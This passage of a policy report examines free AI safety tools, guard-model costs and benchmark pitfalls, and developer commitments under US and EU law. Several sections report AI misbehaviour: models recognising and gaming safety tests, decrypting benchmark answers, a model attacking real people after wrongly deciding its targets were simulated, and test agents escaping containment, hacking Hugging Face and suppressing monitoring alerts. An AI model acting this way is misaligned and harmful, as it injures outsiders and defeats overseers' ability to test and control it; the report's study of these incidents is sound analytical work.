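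### A worked example

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day. A guard model that checks every question and reply makes 60,000 checks in a 30-day month. PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes each and fit on the $10 server. Shieldstral, a guard model from the French developer Mistral, has 3 billion parameters and needs 6 gigabytes, which would be a tight fit.

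The other figures in this table are assumptions about working time and pay, not measurements.

| Item | Assumption | Monthly cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | One small server | $10 |
| Connecting the guard model to the chatbot | 40 hours at $50, once | $167 |
| Writing and testing the policy | 16 hours at $50, once | $67 |
| Reviewing flagged messages | 1 per cent of checks, 2 minutes each, at $20 an hour | $400 |
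| Updates | 8 hours every three months at $50 | $133 |
| **Total** | | **$777** |

Computing accounts for just over 1 per cent of the total cost, which depends most on how often the model flags something. If the flag rate were 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, review alone would cost $2,000 a month, so a free guard model can still be expensive to use if it raises too many false alarms.

Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and would take up 24 gigabytes at the same precision, so it needs a graphics card. Renting a suitable machine all month at an assumed $1 an hour would cost about $730 and nearly double the total. A cheap server without a graphics card may take several seconds to check each message while the customer waits.

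Paying an online service per token, the word fragments that models read, could be much cheaper for a firm this small. One user of open models calculated that the cheapest service would charge $400 to process 8 billion tokens, or 5 cents per million. If each check in the example used 500 tokens, the month's 30 million tokens would cost $1.50. But the firm would be sending its customers' messages to another company, which people who run their own models often want to avoid.

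The first year in the example costs about $9,300. DSIT found that the median business spent £2,000 on AI in 2024, apparently counting only those that had spent something. Including the 31 per cent that reported spending nothing brings the median below £1,000. The comparison is rough, since many firms don't record staff time as AI spending, but it shows why a free guard model can still look expensive to a small business.

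### Kyodo and Coop

The best-documented case of a small organisation adopting one of these tools is Kyodo, a messaging platform for online communities. ROOST wrote the account, and its quotations come from Kyodo's chief executive, a satisfied user whom ROOST chose to feature.

Coop began as Cove, a product that a start-up ran on its own servers. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and spent several months rebuilding it so that other organisations could run it themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Donors funded the purchase before it had produced any results. A small platform would have found it very hard to do this work alone.

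Kyodo's in-house review system had no queues and could group reports only by user, and the backlog kept growing. The team first rebuilt that system around Coop's design, then switched fully to Coop after experimenting with it for two weeks. Kyodo's staff installed Coop on rented servers but struggled at first because the documentation was incomplete. Volunteers and staff in the ROOST community explained error logs, helped with debugging and found ways to save storage space. ROOST also arranged a working session with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports.

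By November 2026, Coop cost Kyodo $260 a month for six reviewers, which ROOST says is 60 per cent less than the alternatives. In one week the team reviewed about 5,600 cases. If each case took only a minute and reviewers earned $15 an hour, their time would cost about $6,100 a month, more than 20 times the hosting bill. Kyodo may pay its reviewers less, or nothing, but it still needs people to review the cases.

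Kyodo also filed 19 reports of child sexual abuse or exploitation in under two weeks. ROOST counts these as threats that would otherwise have gone undetected, but does not say how many reports Kyodo had filed by hand before, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The saving in effort is easier to believe, since the chief executive called the old manual process "absolutely horrible" and said the reporting had been looming over the team.

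ROOST also writes that all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays within Kyodo's systems, but its own diagram shows Coop checking content with an OpenAI service. A small platform that uses such a service depends on OpenAI as well as on free software.

Kyodo was already trying to protect its users but lacked the means. Its case is good evidence that a free tool can help a willing small team if people are available to answer the team's questions. ROOST could give Kyodo close attention partly because ROOST had few teams to support. Giving thousands of deployers the same help would cost far more.

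Some small teams don't look for a tool at all. Garnett, who works for the social network Bluesky, said that new projects built on Bluesky's technology often rely on its moderation, and that a two-person team does not "get to moderation first thing". *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch*, from the industry body the Tech Coalition, describes companies that accept the risk is serious but whose staff are already stretched. Teams that can't run Coop themselves can pay Musubi for a hosted version, but the free software was meant to spare them that cost.

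### Why download counts overstate use

Coop's download figures suggest a much larger following than its list of known users. By 13 September 2026, GitHub had recorded 20,107 copies of the code, made by 2,057 distinct copiers (ROOST, 2026). On the project's page, ROOST lists three users in production, Kyodo, Notion and Musubi, and invites others to add themselves.

Each copier downloaded the code nearly ten times on average. Software teams commonly have automated systems that fetch a fresh copy whenever they test a change, so one engineer can generate hundreds of downloads without any messages passing through the tool. The project's pages had 942 distinct visitors, fewer than half the number of copiers, which also suggests automation. Other copies go to students, people who try the software once, or companies that never finish connecting it.

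The list of three is certainly too short. Coop runs on its users' own servers, and ROOST acknowledges that some organisations use it without having said so. ROOST mentions newsrooms, fan communities and nonprofits among its users but doesn't name them. The true number is somewhere between three and a couple of thousand, a range too wide to show whether voluntary adoption is working. Download counts for guard models are also a poor measure of adoption, because a researcher who downloads a model to test it counts the same as a deployer who runs it on every message.

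### Users who don't want the filter

Cost and lack of time don't explain every gap. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. They collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Members criticised the safety filters of commercial models as "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members liked open-weight models partly because they could set their own standards. Versions with refusals removed were popular for horror stories and erotic role-play. Members tended to see little risk in misuse, arguing that bad actors would exist whatever models were available. Some regarded "safety" as a pretext for large companies to shut out competitors.

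The study can't show how common these views are. Lee and colleagues picked the most discussed threads, which favours contentious subjects, and one researcher did all the coding. Most members were individuals talking about their own use, although some sold customised models or installations to businesses. The discussions also predate gpt-oss-safeguard, which lets each deployer write its own policy. That answers the complaint about other people's rules, but someone who wants no rules at all will not install a guard model, however cheap or easy it becomes.

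Some members had practical complaints about a steep learning curve, scattered code and difficult installation, and one called running a model at home a "usability nightmare". They also found open models weaker than commercial ones in languages other than English. A small business trying to add an open guard model to an open model would face these problems with both.

### The burden of rules on small firms

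For small firms, the main objection to binding rules is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $50,000 legal review takes 5 per cent of the revenue of a firm with sales of $1 million, and 0.005 per cent for one with sales of $1 billion. A free tool lets the small firm decide how much to spend and when. Garnett complains that the biggest social networks ignore new mandates because they expect a grace period, while smaller ones have to follow the letter of the law.

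Evidence on actual costs is thin, even for security software. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act for digital products takes full effect in December 2027. In a 2025 survey by the Linux Foundation and its partners, quoted by Slashdot, manufacturers expected the Act to raise their prices by 6 per cent on average. But 53 per cent were still working out the effect, and the average does not show whether small manufacturers would pay more.

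A larger figure from the same debate, $258,000, is the average labour cost, per release, of maintaining a private copy of open source software, according to daily.dev's *CRA Compliance*, a summary of a Linux Foundation post. Firms bear this cost when they keep their own altered versions instead of contributing repairs to the shared project. The Foundation uses the figure to argue for contributing, and it is not an estimate of the cost of complying with the law.

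Ignorance of the rules may be a bigger problem than their cost. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* reports that 66 per cent of the 843 people in the Foundation's 2026 survey were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, and that 41 per cent of organisations had not determined whether it applied to them. The 66 per cent figure was up from 62 per cent in 2025. With samples of this size the rise could easily be chance, but awareness did not improve. Liu (2026), in *The CRA Readiness Reality*, notes that the hope had been for education and official guidance to improve matters during the year.

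AI laws have so far placed a limited direct burden on small firms in the United States, since the California and New York laws bind only developers. But uncertainty about regulation can also hold businesses back. Of the British businesses in DSIT's telephone survey, 28 per cent said unclear regulation was preventing them from adopting AI or had done so in the past. Slightly fewer, 23 per cent, named cost, and 60 per cent named a lack of skills. Some would presumably prefer fewer rules, but others wanted clearer ones, including a large travel business that told Ipsos the government should establish a standard AI framework.

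Free help, like tools, can lower the cost of complying with a rule. The Linux Foundation's *Taking Stock of the State of European Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Compliance* recommends funding the support and tools that smaller organisations need to comply, and points them to a free 90-minute course. But a firm that has never heard of the Act won't look for the course until someone tells it that it has a duty to comply.

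## Tests of whether the tools work

In the worked example of the shop's chatbot, most of the cost of a free guard model was paying staff to read flagged messages. A buyer therefore needs to know how much harmful text a guard catches and how many false alarms it raises. Published scores can be a poor guide to both, because some depend heavily on how much harmful text the test contained.

### How to score a guard model

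Testers run the guard on messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and compare its verdicts with the labels. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. Many papers also give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

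A guard's precision and F1 depend partly on how common harmful messages are. Suppose that a guard catches 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 messages the guard catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 4 per cent. If 1 message in 10 were harmful, its precision would be 83 per cent.

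Test sets usually contain a much higher share of harmful content than ordinary traffic does. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the makers of a small guard model tested it on 29,053 chatbot replies in 17 languages, of which 16.6 per cent were harmful. Its F1 score of 83.1 beat that of a rival five times its size. It missed 360 harmful replies (a recall of about 93 per cent) and wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless ones (a false positive rate of about 6 per cent). If only 1 reply in 1,000 were harmful, these rates would produce about 66 false alarms for each harmful reply caught.

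A test on real traffic shows the same problem. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compares the Polish guard model of that name with several rivals on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of AI models. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Guard model | Prompts flagged | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 32% |
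| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11% |

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 14 per cent. The three guards in the table found nearly the same number of harmful prompts, but Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 515 harmless ones and Bielik Guard only 19. Bielik Guard had an advantage because it was built for Polish. The annotators also judged each guard by its own definition of harm, so the harmful prompts they found may not be the same.

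Some guards return a score instead of a verdict, which lets the deployer choose how many false alarms to accept. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guards by setting each one's threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of safe items. It reports that its own guard caught 79 per cent of harmful requests and 93 per cent of harmful replies, while the best rivals caught 66 per cent of each. A 5 per cent limit still allows many false alarms, since reviewing that share of the shop's messages would cost about $2,000 a month.

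### Can a guard follow a policy it has never seen?

gpt-oss-safeguard judges each message by a policy that the deployer writes, and the deployer can also set how much the model reasons before it gives a verdict. OpenAI trained the in-house tool behind it, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models had to apply several policies to each message at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger version was correct on 46.3 per cent of messages and the smaller one on 43.6 per cent, against 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. OpenAI's in-house tool reached 52.2 per cent, so the free versions were less accurate than the one the company uses itself. On ToxicChat, a public set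 of questions people had asked a chatbot, GPT-5 did slightly better than either free version.

OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its model, especially on complex risks. Few small deployers have that many examples, so for them the warning is mainly about how much to expect from the tool. OpenAI also says the model is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. In its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which messages to check with a reasoning model.

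The most detailed outside test is *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Melbourne and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies, and a model has to name exactly the rules in each policy that the conversation breaks. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules in an invented vocabulary, so the model can't rely on what it learned about harm in training.

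| Exact answers | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The first column makes the guards look worse than they are. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that got all 16 rules right 38.6 per cent of the time would be judging about 94 per cent of individual rules correctly. The fall to 2 per cent in the second column is a problem, though, because ordinary policies have many exceptions. For example, a shop might ban talk of drugs except for questions about its own cold remedies.

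Checking one rule at a time largely solved that problem, but only after the researchers had worked out which other rules affected each one. A deployer would have to do this itself and then run the model once per rule, an average of about 29 times per message for the policies with exceptions. The answer key is also imperfect. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, and other AI models voted on the right answers. Human experts agreed with over 90 per cent of the answers they sampled, so some of the guards' answers that were marked wrong may be right.

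Image guards have similar trouble. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from none to 59 per cent. The strictest policy forbade even a picture of a couple embracing. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow a policy that has changed. A deployer can easily edit a policy's text, but then has to test whether the guard's verdicts have changed with it.

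### Other languages, other harms, other data

The multilingual HaloGuard missed 22 per cent of harmful replies in Hindi and under 5 per cent in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guards for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, where the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 97. It calls such English results a "deceptive ceiling". OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on exam questions rather than on judging messages. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version answered 85 per cent correctly in Spanish and 60 per cent in Yoruba.

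Scores also vary with the kind of harm. At the 5 per cent limit, Iris Content Guard caught 61 per cent of requests about chemical weapons, compared with an average of 79 per cent for all harmful requests. Another model did better on the chemical weapons requests. *SITO* (2026), an outside test of a company's paid safety service, covered six kinds of harm. For bullying, social engineering and the recruitment of money mules, it estimated that only 18 to 36 per cent of flags would be correct if 1 message in 100 were harmful. The harmless texts in the test were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms.

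For the other three kinds, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English texts. With so few texts, the true false positive rate could still be 3.2 per cent, at which only about one flag in five would be correct.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), Polish engineers at the company Billennium, were unusually open about how such scores can mislead. They compared their guard with Bielik Guard on a public test set in which 97 per cent of the items involved crime. A program that labelled every message as crime would have scored 0.91 out of 1 on one common measure. When they tuned their guard's thresholds on this set, it flagged every safe message as crime. They also found that 899 of the 900 items in another public test had leaked into their training data, so they dropped that test.

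On four further test sets that neither guard's makers had used to choose their model, each guard scored higher on two. Bielik Guard, HaloGuard and Iris Content Guard had each come first in their own makers' comparisons. Makers can get such results without cheating because they choose the language, the definition of harm and the rival guards. A deployer whose traffic differs from the test should expect a lower score, and people trying to get past the filter will lower it further.

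### Would two teams get the same score?

Evaluation frameworks make it easier for two teams to get similar results, because both can run the same dataset, solver and scorer. Some difference will remain, since a model's replies vary from run to run. On a 200-question test where a model answers about 80 per cent of questions correctly, chance alone can put two runs four percentage points or more apart in up to a third of cases.

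Choices about how to run a test can matter much more. On a lenient score that Zhang and colleagues also used, which gives credit for near misses, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b averaged 23.6 when it read the whole policy and 52.4 when it judged one rule at a time, while GPT-5.5's score barely changed. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added 14.5 points on the hardest policies. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, software that lets the model work in steps and check its work, raised its average from 55.2 to 60.4.

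Scoring choices can also change the ranking. Some models refused to judge some of the conversations, and Zhang and colleagues left those cases out. GPT-5.5, which refused 7.9 per cent of the conversations, came first on the lenient score. If refusals had counted as failures, it would have come third, behind Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, although less than a point would have separated the three. Similarly, Górski and colleagues' guard appeared to outperform Bielik Guard, but the lead disappeared once they tuned both guards and not just their own.

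All of these gaps arose within a single team's work. Two teams that share only a test's name could easily report very different scores without either making a mistake. They also need to share the settings, and the most practical way is a common framework that logs them.

Even when a test is repeated exactly, an unchanged model could score higher a year later because answers have leaked. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and some of its answers have appeared online in papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

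### Models that suspect a test

A safety test is useful if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of the Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

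A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to try to measure how often this suspicion affected its behaviour. It found that test awareness shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not report the size of the effect, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

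In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. On this evidence, a test would make the model look more honest than it is. The study was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it tentative.

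Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the score substantially in opposite directions. So an evaluator can't allow for test awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

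In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes the setting is simulated.

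A clean result is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. The most direct check is to compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but those records belong to the developer. An outside tester with a free framework can run the tests but can't make that comparison.

### What a tool can certify

A guard model's logs can show that it checked a message against a particular policy, and the result. Testing the model on labelled messages can show how often such results are correct for a given language, kind of harm and threshold. An evaluation framework can show how a particular version of a model behaved on particular tests with particular settings.

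It is hard to show that a model's failures are rare, even when it behaves the same in tests as in use. By the calculation behind *SITO*'s figure of 3.2 per cent, a tester would need about 3,700 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and about 3.7 million to rule out one above 1 in a million. Software makes the first number easy to reach and the second at least conceivable, but the runs also have to resemble the situations in which the failure would occur.

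Neither kind of tool determines whether a developer should release a model. At the threshold its makers chose, Iris Content Guard misses about four in ten requests about chemical weapons, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the person asking could learn from the model behind it. Somebody has to set the pass mark, preferably before seeing the score. A developer whose model fails can still lower the mark or release the model anyway.

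## How developers behave under promises and under law

A promise or a law can give a developer a reason not to release a model that fails its tests. Companies have made such promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have compared several sets of them with the public record. The record for laws is shorter because the oldest binding rules for powerful models, the European Union's, had applied for only sixteen months by December 2026.

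### The White House promises of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight promises to the US government. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, guard unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random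 would agree about half the time, so many of these scores were judgement calls.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

The separate indicators are more informative than the ranking. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps with marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching insider threats. Eleven companies gave no evidence of guarding their model weights. The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the first fits the company scores it lists. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling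 AI-made sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

This method counts non-disclosure as failure, so a company that guards its weights very well could still fail if it doesn't say how. The scoring was generous in other places. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

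Wang and colleagues relied on documents and did not score companies' replies. A journalist at MIT Technology Review had already asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. They could point to testing, watermarking and safety research, but had less to show on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting. Both checks broadly found that companies were more willing to run tests than to be open with outsiders.

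Neither check can show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were already a better fit for the first group's ordinary business.

### The safety frameworks that followed Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company would find intolerable, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. About eighteen months later, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

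Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The team concedes that nuclear power is a harsh standard for a young industry. It also made a fairer comparison, with the best practices already present in the companies' own frameworks. A company that adopted all of them would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

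Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks nobody has yet identified. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell later whether a company kept its word. The scores rate only what companies wrote, though, and a company can behave better or worse than its text.

Some developers behaved as promised in 2025, though no American law yet required them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each added safeguards to new models that year after their own assessments raised concern about weapons or similar dangers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Developers' extra measures that year included input and output filters, the same kind of protection that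 a guard model gives a small deployer.

A company can also word its framework so that almost nothing would breach it. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by how strongly they push for an action, from "allows" to "demands", and finds no safeguard at the top level. OpenAI asked for systematic testing in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A group of staff recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject the advice or decide without it. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

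The main finding follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demands" for things nobody can work around, and they describe the framework as just a PDF file, so no voluntary document could have met their standard. They also say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-led the board committee that can reverse these decisions, but he had left it in September 2024. The chief executive's override power is stronger evidence because it is written into the framework. That power also matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, since a chief executive who uses a power the framework grants hasn't broken it.

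Companies also revise these documents, and they don't always tell readers. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version from the 12 developers, traced 710 commitments from one version to the next, and checked whether each company's changelog or announcement disclosed the material changes. The companies clearly disclosed 36 per cent of these changes, partly disclosed 34 per cent and omitted 30 per cent. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly disclose 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

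An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, was the only human to check it. Repeated runs of the same model agreed closely, but they could all share a mistake. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is also one of the 12 companies. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent revisions that show every edit, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

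### Developers who give the weights away

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to drop its refusals, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Developers who publish weights therefore have to do most of their safety work before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines what developers reported about ten of the most downloaded open models released in 2025. Six described how they had selected or cleaned the training data, some in one to three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published tests of what happens when somebody retrains the model to misbehave.

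The researchers call the comparison qualitative. It covers what developers reported, so some may have run tests they never wrote up. A deployer choosing between the models has only those reports to rely on.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found similarly uneven practices in mid-2025. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and Mistral had published a framework only for moderating inputs. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, had warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek released an updated R1 for free download that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But the weakest-link problem remains, because one company's caution does little if people can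 download a comparable model elsewhere.

Free test software was already available to all of these developers. Inspect, for example, had been public since May 2024.

### Three laws and their limits

The laws differ most in whom they cover and how much a breach can cost. The table gives the statutory terms. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps used to train a model, a rough measure of its size.

| | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
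|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

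A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million. In California, the smallest company that can be fined faces a maximum of 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue for one violation.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but did not propose changing the start date of the rules for AI models. Developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. Most large developers show compliance through a code of practice, which requires signatories to keep a safety framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, and four months is too short a time to show how firmly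 it will use that power.

New York has no compliance record, because its act had not yet taken effect. California has nearly a year of one.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, if they materially change it, to post the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Zhu found signs that companies are paying attention. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework that repeats the law's language on changes almost word for word. It includes an itemised changelog, which the law doesn't require, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

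The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident of its compliance, and the attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company just has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. The dispute was partly about whether OpenAI's rules were clear, and Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that nobody knew what would legally count as violating a framework.

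In a much larger incident in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the model host Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered none of the state's disclosure rules. As passed, SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this was a break-in to a computer system.

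OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. The request covered only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. A month later Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher law two years earlier, ordered state agencies to write AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November the state set out its next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Newsom also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

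### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

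OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

Bonta brought the case under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. Much of the complaint concerns promises. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight and then broke its own policies. If a court accepts that argument, voluntary commitments will be partly enforceable, because a company that advertises precautions it doesn't take is deceiving its customers.

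The total penalty is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and to change them. An order to change them would probably matter more than the fines.

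Part of the case rests on what OpenAI chose to reveal. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's announcement that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that expects its disclosures to be cited in a complaint has a reason to disclose less. A reporting duty on all developers would weaken that reason, because withholding information would also carry a risk.

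A few days earlier, four nonprofits had filed a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of other alleged incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

### Auditors by agreement

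The White House Accord on Super Intelligence falls between a bare promise and a law. It is a set of voluntary commitments signed with the president on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

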